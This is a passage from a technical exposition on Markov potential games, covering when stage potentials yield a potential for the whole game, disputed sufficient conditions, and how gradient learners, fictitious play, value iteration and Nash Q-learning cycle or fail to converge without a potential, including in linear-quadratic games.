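The counterexample still works if the state is sometimes wrong. In the paper's full version of the game, the state is wrong with some probability, so both states can always occur, as the convergence theorems require. The sum around the loop is then 3 times the discounted number of extra rounds in which the second agent cooperates because the first one does. At γ = 0.9, the sum falls from 27 to about 24.4 if the state is wrong 1% of the time, and to about 14.7 if it is wrong 10% of the time. At 50%, the agents' actions have no effect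 on the state, so the sum is zero.

### Conflict, agreement and congestion

Leonardos and colleagues give a two-state example in which the agents' actions don't affect their immediate rewards, so any constant is a potential for each stage game. In one state the first agent gets 2 and the second gets 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Each agent has two actions. Play stays in the same state if the agents choose the same action and moves to the other state if they choose different ones. Each agent prefers the state where it gets 2, so in either state one agent wants the actions to match and the other wants them to differ.

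The agents are therefore playing matching pennies over where to go next, and the game has no deterministic equilibrium. Every Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium, so this game has no potential. It has no ordinal potential either, because an ordinal potential would be highest at one of the finitely many deterministic joint policies, and that policy would be an equilibrium.

In their next example, the agents broadly agree. Both have to choose between actions 0 and 1, with these rewards:

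| First agent, second agent | Rewards | Stage potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 5, 2 | 4 |
| 0, 1 | −1, −2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | −5, −4 | −6 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 4 | 2 |

If both agents choose 0, they play again. Otherwise the game moves to a final state where neither earns anything. The gains around the loop of four deterministic deviations again sum to $3\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so there is no exact potential. But the stage potential is an ordinal potential for the Markov game. In both the one-shot game and the Markov game, the first agent gains by choosing 0 more often exactly when the second chooses it more than 1/6 of the time, and the second gains by choosing 0 more often exactly when the first chooses it more than 2/3 of the time.

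That agreement depends on the specific rewards. Each agent's expected reward at its threshold is 0, the same as in the final state, so it is indifferent to whether play continues. If the first agent got 1 more for every outcome in the table, its one-shot threshold would stay at 1/6, but at γ = 0.9 its threshold in the Markov game would fall to about 0.154. Between those thresholds, the stage potential would rank that agent's choices in the wrong order. A constant that makes no difference in a one-shot game can matter in a Markov game, because the agents affect how long they keep receiving it.

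The experiment by Leonardos and colleagues with eight agents and four facilities has the same problem. An agent at a facility earns the facility's weight times the number of agents there, so both the good and the bad state are potential games. Suppose four agents always choose facility A and two always choose D, which has the highest weight. A seventh agent switches between always choosing A, which overcrowds it and permanently brings on the bad state, and always choosing C, which does not. The eighth switches between always choosing B and choosing B in the good state but D in the bad one.

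The seventh agent's two switches cancel out, because the eighth agent never shares a facility with it. The eighth agent's switches do not. Changing policy makes no difference to it while the good state lasts, but in the bad state it earns $3w_D$ per round at D instead of $w_B$ at B, where $w_D$ and $w_B$ are the weights. The gains round the loop sum to

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(3w_D-w_B),$$

which is positive. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't cover this game, and the agents' success in all ten runs is evidence about learning without an exact potential.

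### Conditions that work

Stage potentials carry over to the whole game if no agent can influence its own stream of dummy terms. The simplest way to ensure this is to make the transitions independent of the agents' actions. An agent's deviation then affects neither the sequence of states nor the other agents' actions, since their policies depend only on the state, and the discounted sum of stage potentials is a potential for the whole game. This case allows for changes that the agents don't cause, such as the weather, but it excludes most of what makes a Markov game interesting. *Gradient play in stochastic games* describes such a game as merely a collection of potential games, and *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) points out that a potential severely restricts the transitions unless the agents have common interests.

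If all agents have identical rewards, a Markov game has a potential function whatever its transitions, because there are no dummy terms. A designer can always make rewards identical by giving each agent the sum of everyone's rewards, but that changes the game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that doing this to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium.

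A less drastic solution is to give each agent its own state, as in the wireless example, where each user drains and sees only its own battery. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that a game of this type has a potential if each agent's reward is a common function of all states and actions plus a term that depends only on the other agents' states and actions. Agent $i$ can't change the other agents' states, and they can't see its state, so nothing it does affects their behaviour or the extra term in its reward.

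Both restrictions matter. In a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent has its own state, which records only that agent's last action, so each agent's action affects only its own state. If the agents can see both states, they can still use *Coop*, and the loop still sums to 27. If each agent sees only its own state, *Coop* is no longer available and the game has a potential.

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, overlook the second restriction. They study agents with separate states who see only noisy signals of their own state. At one point they say that a potential over states and actions, together with separate transitions, gives the whole game a potential even for policies that depend on everyone's state. The modified prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample. In their setting, which has a fixed number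 of rounds $H$ and no discounting, the gains around the loop sum to $3(H-1)$. The claim does hold for the policies their agents learn, which depend only on each agent's own signals and actions.

Leonardos and colleagues also give a more general condition, which applies to the dummy terms directly. For every agent $i$ and every pair of states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\nabla_{\pi_i(s)}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t u^i_{s_t}(a_{-i,t})\;\Big|\;s_0=s'\Big]=c_s\mathbf{1}.$$

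The right side is a list of equal numbers, so raising the probability of any action in state $s$ has the same effect on the agent's total dummy terms. Probabilities must sum to one, so raising some means lowering others by the same amount. The effects cancel, and the agent's policy can't change the total. This condition is close to assuming the conclusion, since it has to hold at every joint policy, and checking it is about as hard as checking for a potential.

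Leonardos and colleagues describe this condition in words as dummy terms that are equal across all states, but that description is too weak. In the two-state prisoner's dilemma, the dummy terms are −1 and −4 in both states, yet an agent can change how often it gets each one. The condition holds if an agent's dummy term is a single constant, whatever the state and the others' actions.

Whether the condition holds can also depend on how one writes the stage potentials. Adding a number to the potential of one state and subtracting it from all the dummy terms there gives an equally valid stage potential. Suppose two agents always get the same reward, which includes a bonus in a good state. The condition holds if the bonus is counted in the potential, but fails if it is counted in the dummy terms, because the agents can influence how often they are in the good state.

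### The dispute over state transitivity

Mguni (2020), in *Stochastic Potential Games*, tried to do without such restrictions. The paper starts from a Markov game whose stage games have potentials and builds a dual problem, in which a single decision-maker picks everyone's actions to maximise the discounted sum of the stage potentials. Mguni claims that the solution is an equilibrium of the original game, which would make the equilibrium computable in polynomial time, and presents letting agents respond to the whole state as an advantage over earlier work. *Gradient play in stochastic games* observed that its two-state prisoner's dilemma satisfies Mguni's conditions, and that some of Mguni's propositions "would need more consideration".

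In 2021 Mguni and colleagues proposed a condition called state transitivity. For every agent $i$, every two states $s$ and $s'$ and every joint action $a$,

$$r_i(s,a)-r_i(s',a)=\phi(s,a)-\phi(s',a).$$

If the state changes while the actions stay the same, every agent's reward must change by the same amount. Combined with stage potentials, this condition means the dummy terms don't depend on the state.

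The two-state prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, since both sides of the equation are zero. State transitivity therefore does not guarantee a potential in the sense used here. But the 2021 paper uses a looser notion of a potential game, and its theorem claims only that the solution to the dual problem is a deterministic equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma is consistent with that claim, because maximising the number of defectors makes both agents defect in every state, which is an equilibrium.

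A counterexample to the weaker claim came from Fardno and Zahedi (2024), in *Beyond Theorems*. The state $s$ and both agents' actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the next state is simply the first agent's action $a_1$. The rewards are

$$r_1=s-(s-a_2)^2-\frac{4}{2-a_2},\qquad r_2=s-(s-a_2)^2.$$

The stage potential is $r_2$. The first agent's action affects neither reward within a step, and the first agent's dummy term, $-4/(2-a_2)$, depends only on the second agent's action, so state transitivity holds.

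The dual problem has a single solution: the first agent always chooses 1, which keeps the state as high as possible, and the second agent matches the state. This is not an equilibrium. If the second agent keeps matching the state, the first agent does better by always choosing 0:

| First agent's action | State from the second step on | Second agent's action | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
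|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dual solution) | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The first agent gains 1 in every step after the first, for a discounted total of 9 at γ = 0.9. The dual problem omits the first agent's dummy term, which gets worse as the second agent's action rises. The second agent's action follows the state, which the first agent sets. The example also shows that it isn't enough for only one agent to control the transitions.

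The game does have a deterministic equilibrium, in which the first agent always chooses 0 and the second matches the state. Fardno and Zahedi therefore refute the method for finding an equilibrium, but their game does not show that a deterministic equilibrium can fail to exist. *Markov Population Potential Game* still lists this condition, state transitivity, among the proposed sufficient conditions for a potential, and objects only that it is restrictive and hard to verify.

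### Conditions from 2025 and 2026

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calls the search for a potential the most valuable structural check before choosing a learning algorithm, and offers two sufficient conditions that it says cover most cases. One is a common reward, which is correct. The other is a reward of the form

$$r_i(s,a)=r^{\text{shared}}(s,a)+g_i(s,a_i),$$

where the second term depends on the state and the agent's own action. The prisoner's dilemma has this form, since an agent's payoff is −1, minus 2 for every defector, plus 3 if the agent itself defects. So do the fishing boats, with a shared part of zero. Neither the two-state dilemma nor the game of boats that keep their own catches has a potential.

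The form is sufficient for a one-shot game because the shared part plus everyone's own-action terms is a potential. An agent that deviates changes only the shared part and its own term. In a Markov game, the deviation can also change what the other agents collect later from their own-action terms. For example, a boat that empties the lake reduces the other boat's future catches. The sum of all the terms includes that loss, but the value of the boat that caused it does not. The condition must therefore also restrict the transitions.

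*Markov Population Potential Game* (Brock et al., 2025) relaxes the requirement of separate states. It allows agents to share part of the state, provided that a change in one agent's own state and action does not affect the transition probabilities of the other agents' states. As with fully separate states, the aim is to keep an agent from influencing the others' future.

*Markov Population Potential Game* adds a condition for very large populations. Let $x(s,a)$ be the share of drivers who are in state $s$ and take action $a$. The rewards must be symmetric, so that extra drivers on one road affect the reward on another as much as the reverse. This gives each stage a potential. In addition, for all $s$, $a$ and $s'$,

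$$\sum_{s'',a''}\frac{\partial P(s'\mid s'',a'',x)}{\partial x(s,a)}\,x(s'',a'')=0.$$

Extra drivers may change where other drivers end up, but the total number of other drivers arriving in each state must stay the same. For example, heavier traffic may divert some drivers from the centre to the suburbs only if it diverts equally many from the suburbs to the centre.

This condition has a different purpose from the earlier ones. In a very large population, a single driver has almost no effect on traffic and considers only its own reward. But the potential is a function of the whole traffic flow, so its slope would include the effect of extra drivers on everyone else's movements. The condition removes that effect, so the slope equals the value a driver gets from the action. A special case that is easier to check requires the cross-effects on transitions to be symmetric and the transition probabilities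 to stay the same when all flows grow in proportion. According to the paper, transport applications often meet the condition on rewards but generally don't meet the one on transitions.

### A potential even though one state has none

Stage potentials are not necessary for a Markov potential game either, because later rewards can cancel the conflict in a state. Leonardos and colleagues construct a Markov potential game with a state in which the agents play matching pennies for 1 and −1. Each pair of coin choices leads to its own state, where the agents have no choice to make and each receives the other's matching-pennies payoff divided by γ. After discounting, this exactly offsets the win or loss.

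The game then moves to a state with a stage potential, and from there it returns to matching pennies with a fixed probability at each step. Matching pennies contributes nothing to either agent's value, and neither agent can influence how long the game stays in the other state, so the whole game has a potential. If the probability of returning depended on the agents' actions, they could again influence how often they collect dummy terms, and the argument would fail.

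This construction is a case of reward shaping, which adds rewards without changing the agents' incentives. At every step, each agent $i$ receives an extra reward $\gamma\Psi_i(s_{t+1})-\Psi_i(s_t)$, where $\Psi_i$ can be any function of the state. In the discounted sum, all the extra terms cancel except $-\Psi_i(s_0)$, which no policy can change. The coin game results from starting with zero rewards for the coins and setting $\Psi_i$ to agent $i$'s coin payoff divided by $\gamma$ in the four states that follow, and to zero elsewhere.

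Shaping can turn any Markov potential game into one whose stage games have no potential, if the actions influence the next state enough. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* stresses that $\Psi_i$ must depend on the state, not on the other agents' actions.

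## What do independent learners do when there is no potential?

Without a potential, the proofs that independent learners reach an equilibrium no longer apply. The learners may still reach one, as the eight agents choosing among four facilities did in all ten runs. But in some games they provably never settle, and in others researchers have seen them cycle in simulations.

If the steps are small enough, a potential rules out cycles because every joint update raises it. Without one, learners can end up in periodic orbits, as Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) stress in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*.

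### Circles in matching pennies

Matching pennies is a simple one-state example of the problem. Let $x$ be the first agent's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let $y$ be the same difference for the second agent. Both lie between −1 and 1, and both are zero at the only equilibrium. The expected payoffs are $u_1=xy$ and $u_2=-xy$.

The first agent's gradient is $y$ and the second's is $-x$. In the limit of very small steps, called gradient flow, the policies therefore follow

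$$\frac{dx}{dt}=y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-x,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2)=2xy-2xy=0.$$

The distance from the equilibrium never changes, so the agents circle it forever. While the second agent shows heads more often than tails, the first moves towards heads. The second then moves towards tails, the first follows, and so on.

Real learners take steps of some size $\eta$. If both update at once, then

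$$(x+\eta y)^2+(y-\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Every update moves the agents further out. With $\eta=0.1$, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, so agents that start at a distance of 0.1 reach a distance of 1 after about 463 steps, or just over seven laps. At that distance, an agent's probability of heads reaches 0 or 1 during each lap. The projection then holds it there until its gradient changes sign, and the learners keep circling close to the largest circle that fits within the allowed probabilities.

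A smaller fixed step only delays this. With $\eta=0.01$, it takes about 46,000 steps. With steps that shrink as $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on, the distance grows by a factor of at most 1.9, but it never shrinks, so the agents keep circling more and more slowly.

The order of updates also matters. If the second agent updates only after seeing the first agent's new policy, $x^2+y^2+\eta xy$ stays constant, so the learners neither spiral outwards nor approach the equilibrium. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove both results for a version of this game without limits on $x$ and $y$. They study neural networks that learn to produce images by trying to fool a second network, which learns to spot the fakes. They argue that this training is often unstable partly because plain gradient steps oscillate even without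 noise. Adding averaging and a look-ahead step raised standard image-quality scores by 4–6%.

### Averages that settle

The average of the policies behaves much better than the policies themselves. In matching pennies, $x$ is minus the speed at which $y$ changes, so the average of $x$ over a time $T$ is

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T x\,dt=\frac{y(0)-y(T)}{T}.$$

Since $y$ stays between −1 and 1, this average shrinks to zero, and so does the average of $y$. For alternating steps, Gidel and colleagues find that the averages approach the equilibrium at a rate of $1/(\eta t)$. *On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a $1/T$ rate for zero-sum games in which the agents choose valid probabilities and some equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. For simultaneous steps of constant size, a standard regret bound implies that the two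 averages' distances from zero eventually sum to at most $\eta$.

Agents' strategies can average to an equilibrium even when they are away from it at a particular moment. When $x=0$ and $y=1$, the second agent always shows heads, and the first could gain 1 by always showing heads too. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that proofs based on averages cannot distinguish a system that settles from one that cycles. It adds that using an average can take a lot of memory in practice, since some methods would have to store millions of neural-network parameters at every step.

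Something similar holds for every one-shot game with two agents and two actions each, even if it is not zero-sum. In 2000, Singh, Kearns and Mansour proved in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* that under gradient flow, either the policies converge to an equilibrium or the average payoffs converge to those of an equilibrium. Which of the two happens depends on the mixed derivatives of the agents' payoffs, the same quantities that decide whether a potential exists:

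- If they have the same sign, the game has a weighted potential, and the policies almost always end at a deterministic equilibrium.
- If one of them is zero, that agent's gradient is constant. It moves to one of its two actions, and the other agent then settles as well.
- If they have opposite signs, the policies move along ellipses. They circle forever if the centre of the ellipses is a valid pair of policies, and otherwise they run into the edge and stop.

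When learners circle on an ellipse, their average payoffs exactly equal those at its centre, which is the equilibrium. In two-player games with two actions each, if the eight payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, one game in eight has no deterministic equilibrium, and these are the games in which learners circle. Learners therefore don't circle in most of these random games, although half of all such games lack even a weighted potential.

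### Shapley's game

When two agents have three actions each, even their average play can fail to converge. Shapley proved this in 1964 for fictitious play, a learning rule in which each agent plays the best reply to the frequencies of the other's past actions. Fictitious play is not strictly independent learning, because each agent has to see the other's actions. It was already known to converge in two-agent zero-sum games and in games with two actions each.

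In Shapley's numerical example, two agents each choose 1, 2 or 3. The first gets 1 if the numbers match. The second gets 1 if its number is one lower than the first agent's, where 3 counts as one lower than 1. All other payoffs are zero. Whichever agent has just missed out wants to switch:

| Choices | Payoffs | Next switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | second agent to 3 |
| 1, 3 | 0, 1 | first agent to 3 |
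| 3, 3 | 1, 0 | second agent to 2 |
| 3, 2 | 0, 1 | first agent to 2 |
| 2, 2 | 1, 0 | second agent to 1 |
| 2, 1 | 0, 1 | first agent to 1 |

The deviating agent gains 1 at each switch, so the gains around this loop sum to 6 and the game has no potential. It has no ordinal potential either, because an ordinal potential would have to rise at every switch and still return to its starting value.

In fictitious play, an agent switches actions only when the other agent's new action has become frequent enough to outweigh the past, which takes longer as the history grows. Shapley showed that each pair of choices lasts about 1.466 times as long as the one before it, so a full round of six takes almost ten times as long as the previous round. Each pair makes up about 32% of the record by the time it ends, so the averages keep moving. Each agent's frequency for each action swings between about 13%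 and 59% and never settles at the only equilibrium, one third.

Both agents get higher average payoffs by cycling than they would in equilibrium. At every point in the cycle one of them gets 1, whereas in equilibrium each averages only 1/3. Over a long cycle, each agent's average payoff stays between about 0.41 and 0.59. When learners fail to reach an equilibrium, their play is unstable and the equilibrium doesn't predict it, but they can all be better off.

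Gradient learners cannot settle in this game either. Each agent has two free probabilities, so the policies can deviate from the equilibrium in four directions. With the payoffs above, a small deviation under gradient flow grows at rate ½ in two of these directions and shrinks at the same rate in the other two. Learners that start near the equilibrium therefore almost always move away from it, and there is no other point at which they could stop.

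Shapley's proof covers a whole class of games with the same ordering of payoffs, whatever the rule for breaking ties, and also works when the agents move alternately. It depends on where play begins, however. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) started from random mixed policies instead of a fixed action and reached the equilibrium only about a third of the time in a representative game, so the title overstates the result.

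People's average play seems to stay closer to equilibrium than learning theory suggests. In the experiments in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, pairs of subjects repeatedly played one of two three-action games, each with a single equilibrium that requires randomising. Theory predicted that learning would be stable in one game and unstable in the other if the payoffs were high enough. Play cycled strongly, but average play was close to equilibrium in both games, at both high and low payoffs.

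### A game of taking turns

In the games so far, agents have to randomise because they move at the same time and would lose by being predictable. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, found that with several states the same can happen when only one agent acts at a time and everyone sees everything. Their game has two states. In one it is the first agent's turn, and in the other it is the second agent's. The agent whose turn it is can keep the turn or send it to the other, with these rewards:

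| Turn | Action | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| first agent | keep | 1 | 0 |
| first agent | send | 0 | 3 |
| second agent | keep | 3 | 1 |
| second agent | send | 0 | 0 |

Each agent earns 1 by keeping its own turn, but it earns 3 when the other does something that suits it. The discount factor is ¾. The best policy for each agent depends on what the other does:

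| Agent | If the other | Value of always keeping | Value of always sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | keeps | 4 | 9 |
| first | sends | 4 | 0 |
| second | keeps | 4 | 0 |
| second | sends | 4 | 5.14 |

These are values from the start of the agent's own turn. If the second agent keeps, the first does better by sending. The second then does better by sending as well. Once the second sends, the first does better by keeping, and the second then does better by keeping too. No pair of deterministic policies is stable, so this game cannot have a potential. Every stage game still has a potential, because only one agent has a choice in each state and that agent's reward serves as the potential.

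In the only stationary equilibrium, the first agent sends with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 5/12. At those probabilities, each agent is indifferent between its two actions.

The paper does not study gradient learners, but the game is small enough to work out what they do. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the first and second agents send, and let play start in either state with equal probability. Differentiating the values gives

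$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{2(1+6q)(5-12q)}{(1+3p+3q)^2},\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{4(1+6p)(3p-2)}{(1+3p+3q)^2}.$$

Apart from the shared denominator, which affects only the speed, the change in $p$ depends only on $q$ and the change in $q$ only on $p$. It follows that

$$24p^3-18p^2-8p+48q^3-18q^2-10q$$

stays constant, just as $x^2+y^2$ does in matching pennies. This quantity has a minimum at the equilibrium, so learners that start nearby go round it in closed loops. With simultaneous steps of a fixed size they spiral outwards. The circling of matching pennies thus carries over to a game with real states, where the conflict arises entirely from how each agent's policy affects the other's future.

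### Why value iteration misses the equilibrium

Zinkevich and colleagues mainly studied a different approach, value iteration, in which a program that knows the whole game tries to compute an equilibrium. The program starts with a guess at each agent's value in every state. From these values it computes Q-values, which are an agent's reward for an action plus the discounted value of the next state. The Q-values define a one-step game in each state. The program selects an equilibrium of each of these games, uses it to compute new values, and repeats. For a single agent, this procedure always finds an optimal policy.

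In the turn-taking game, the learners' choices cycle. If all values start at zero, both agents choose keep in the first round. Only the first agent sends in the second round, both send in the third, only the second agent sends in the fourth, and both keep again in the fifth. This is the same loop of best replies as before.

The failure has a deeper cause than an unlucky start. At the equilibrium, the Q-values are:

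| Turn | Action | First agent's Q-value | Second agent's Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| first agent | keep | 4 | 4 |
| first agent | send | 4 | 6 |
| second agent | keep | 7 | 4 |
| second agent | send | 3 | 4 |

The agent whose turn it is has the same Q-value for both actions, so any mixture of the two is equally good by those values. But only one mixture makes the other agent indifferent, and the Q-values do not determine which.

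Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005), in *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games*, illustrate this by adding $x$ to the first agent's reward when it sends and to its reward when the second agent keeps. The first agent is now willing to send for a lower value in the second agent's state, and its value there falls from $16/3$ to $16/3-4x/3$. The discounted fall offsets the extra reward in every Q-value, so the table above stays the same. But the second agent's equilibrium probability of sending rises to $5/12+x/3$.

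With $x=1$, for example, the second agent has to send with probability ¾ instead of 5/12. A method that computes the policy from Q-values alone would give the same policy for both games, so it would be wrong for at least one of them. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type has a counterpart with the same equilibrium Q-values but a different equilibrium policy. They also prove that in their example, value iteration starting from zero never converges to the equilibrium values, whichever rule selects the one-step equilibrium. Storing state values alongside Q-values might avoid the problem, since the state values of the two games differ, but Zinkevich and colleagues knew of no algorithm that did so.

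### Cyclic equilibria

Zinkevich and colleagues propose treating the cycle itself as the solution. A cyclic policy is a finite list of stationary policies that the agents use in order and then repeat. It is a cyclic equilibrium if no agent can gain by deviating at any point in the list. Unlike tit-for-tat, a cyclic policy does not react to the other agents' behaviour, so the agents need only a common clock.

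A smaller game from the slides by Greenwald and colleagues makes this concrete. Agents A and B take turns, and the one whose turn it is can quit or send the turn to the other. If A quits, A gets 1 and B gets −2. If B quits, A gets 2 and B gets −1. Sending pays nothing. A wants B to quit, and B would like to put off quitting but would rather quit than let A do it. When the discount factor is above ½, no deterministic stationary policy is an equilibrium. At 2/3, however, this cycle of four steps is:

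| Step | A's action if it has the turn | B's action if it has the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | quit | send |
| 2 | send | send |
| 3 | send | quit |
| 4 | quit | quit |

In step 3, for instance, B can quit for −1. If it sends instead, A quits in step 4 and B gets −2 one step later, discounted to −4/3, so B quits. In step 2, B can safely send, because A will send the turn back in step 3 and B can quit in step 4. That postpones the loss of 1 by two steps and reduces it to 4/9.

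The cycle gets longer as the agents become more patient. According to a later version of the slides (2006), it has 4 steps at a discount factor of 2/3, 8 steps at 0.9 and 693,149 steps at 0.999999. Both agents send during almost all of the longest cycle. A is willing to wait for B to quit as long as a future payoff of 2 is worth more than 1 today. At a discount factor of 0.999999, a payoff takes about 693,147 steps to lose half its value.

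Value iteration finds such cycles. It computes policies backwards from the future, so they have to be read in reverse order. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that, for the turn-taking games without a deterministic equilibrium, it reaches an exact cyclic equilibrium after finitely many rounds if it breaks ties in favour of the highest total payoff.

For other games the evidence comes from experiments. Zinkevich and colleagues generated two-agent games with random whole-number rewards from 0 to 99, random deterministic transitions and a discount factor of ¾. They ran value iteration for 1,000 rounds on each:

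- They tested 1,000 turn-taking games for each combination of 2 to 5 states and 2 to 10 actions. Of the games in which the method did not find a stationary equilibrium, 48% had no deterministic one to find. In the rest there was one, but the method missed it. It settled into a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99% of the games.
- In games with simultaneous moves, failures became more common as the number of states grew. With ten states and three actions, none of the eight versions of value iteration that they tried found a stationary equilibrium in 26% of the games. A cyclic equilibrium turned up about 99% of the time. In these games the equilibrium may require a referee who tells each agent privately what to do.

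These results are about a central program with full knowledge of the game, so they do not show that independent learners end up in a cyclic equilibrium. In a cyclic equilibrium no player can gain by switching strategies, whereas a gradient learner that circles the random equilibrium could gain at nearly every moment by switching to its best reply.

The games above have cyclic equilibria as well as a stationary one that is hard to find. Thuijsman, Vrieze and Flesch (1997) describe a three-agent Markov game that has only cyclic equilibria, and no stationary policies are even approximately an equilibrium. Every finite game with discounting has a stationary equilibrium, so their example depends on agents valuing the distant future as much as the present.

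### The gap in the proof for Nash Q-learning

Several methods are designed to learn equilibrium Q-values from experience instead of computing them from a known game. The best known is Nash Q-learning, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman proposed in 1998. Each agent keeps a table of Q-values for every agent and updates it assuming that, from the next state on, all agents will play a Nash equilibrium of the one-step game defined by the current Q-values. This requires each agent to observe the others' rewards, which independent learning doesn't allow.

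Hu and Wellman's convergence proof relied on a lemma that the update is a contraction, meaning that it reduces the largest difference between any two sets of Q-values to at most a fixed fraction of what it was. Repeated updates then bring any two starting points together. The update is a contraction for a single agent because the maximum of a list of numbers cannot change by more than the largest change in its entries.

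Equilibrium payoffs do not have this property in general, as the turn-taking game shows. On the second agent's turn, its Q-values for keeping and sending are both 4, while the first agent's are 7 and 3. If the second agent's Q-value for keeping is 4.01 instead, it keeps and the first agent gets 7. If that Q-value is 3.99, the second agent sends and the first agent gets 3, so a difference of 0.02 in one agent's Q-value changes the other's payoff by 4.

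Hu and Wellman knew that their result needed some restriction and stated conditions for it. In *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling (2000) found a flaw in the proof of the lemma, gave a counterexample, and stated stronger assumptions under which the lemma holds. These assumptions restrict all the one-step games that arise during learning. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Veloso (2000) point out that nobody can predict whether the assumptions will continue to hold as learning proceeds.

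Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, later proved convergence under such restrictions and tested the method in two games in which agents move around a grid. Both games violated the restrictions during learning, but the method still converged every time in the first game and sometimes failed to converge in the second. The restrictions are therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

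### Linear-quadratic games

The strongest results on policy gradient with real states come from linear-quadratic games, a standard model in control engineering. Several controllers act on one system, like two people who each have a steering wheel for the same car but disagree about where it should go. The state is a list of numbers $z$ that changes according to

$$z(t+1)=Az(t)+\sum_i B_iu_i(t),$$

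where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s control and the matrices $A$ and $B_i$ describe how the system responds. Each agent wants to minimise its own total expected cost

$$f_i=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big[z(t)^{\!\top}Q_iz(t)+u_i(t)^{\!\top}R_iu_i(t)\Big],$$

which penalises both large values of the state and strong use of the controls. (Here $Q_i$ is a cost matrix and has nothing to do with Q-values.) An agent's policy is a matrix $K_i$, with $u_i=-K_iz$. There is no discounting, so the costs are finite only if the policies together keep the system stable.

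*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) first shows that every stationary point in these games is a Nash equilibrium, as in finite Markov games, provided that the random initial state varies in every direction. This is because, when the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent faces an ordinary one-agent control problem, in which a zero gradient implies an optimal policy. Games in general do not have this property, and Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry construct some in which gradient learners are drawn to points where at least one agent could still gain by deviating.

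The learners can move away from the equilibrium. Let $\lambda$ be an eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives of all the agents' gradients at the equilibrium. If all agents use the same small step size $\eta$, each update multiplies a small deviation of the policies in the corresponding direction by about $1-\eta\lambda$. The deviation shrinks if $\lambda$ has a positive real part and grows if the real part is negative. The equilibrium is a strict saddle if some eigenvalues have positive real parts, others have negative real parts, and none has a real part of zero.

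An equilibrium can be a saddle even though each agent is at its own minimum there. Suppose two agents have one parameter each, each agent's cost has second derivative 1 in its own parameter, and the mixed derivatives are $a$ for the first agent's cost and $b$ for the second's. The matrix of these derivatives has eigenvalues $1\pm\sqrt{ab}$, so one is negative if $ab>1$. In that case, when the second agent moves by 1, the first agent's best reply moves by $-a$, and the second agent's best reply to that moves by $ab$, which is more than the original move. Neither agent gains by moving alone, but a joint disturbance can grow.

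Mazumdar and colleagues prove that if the equilibrium is a strict saddle, policy gradient almost surely avoids it, even if the agents start at random points in a small region around it and take arbitrarily small steps. By a classical theorem on dynamical systems, the points near a saddle that do not move away lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, such as a curve in a plane. For small steps, the update can be run backwards from that surface to find every starting point that leads to it. These points form a countable collection of equally thin sets, which together have probability zero. The agents also almost surely avoid the equilibrium when their gradient estimates are noisy but unbiased and their steps shrink over time.

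This cannot happen with a single agent or in a zero-sum linear-quadratic game. Learners in a game with a potential also avoid saddle points, but they can go to a maximum of the potential instead. If a game's only equilibrium is a saddle, learners that leave it have no stationary policies to settle on.

To estimate how common such games are, Mazumdar and colleagues randomly sampled two-agent games with a two-dimensional state and one control per agent, so each agent learns two parameters. They fixed the first agent's matrices and described the second agent's with three numbers, $b$ for its effect on the system and $q$ and $r$ for its costs. For each setting, they drew 1,000 matrices $A$ with entries between 0 and 1, computed an equilibrium numerically and checked the eigenvalues. Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient would almost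 surely avoid. The share was highest at $b=0$, $q=0.01$ and $r\approx0.35$. With $b=0$, it was at least 5% for every $q$ and $r$ they tried.

They found none when they varied $b$ between −0.5 and 0.5 with $q=0.01$ and $r=0.1$. The paper does not explain this result, which is hard to reconcile with the 5% at $b=0$ because the eigenvalues change continuously with $b$. The games also come from one narrow family, so although the search shows that strict saddles are easy to find, it is weak evidence of how often they occur elsewhere.

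The theorem shows that the learners leave the equilibrium, but not where they go. To find out, Mazumdar and colleagues ran policy gradient in two of the games from their search, with a step size of 0.05 and starting points within 0.25 of the equilibrium. In one game the eigenvalues were 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06, so the fastest-growing deviation increases by about 1% per update, or tenfold in about 220 updates. In both games the learners left the equilibrium and settled into a limit cycle, a closed loop that they kept repeating. Different starting points led to the same loop. Learning in a third game, with three agents, also ended in a limit cycle.

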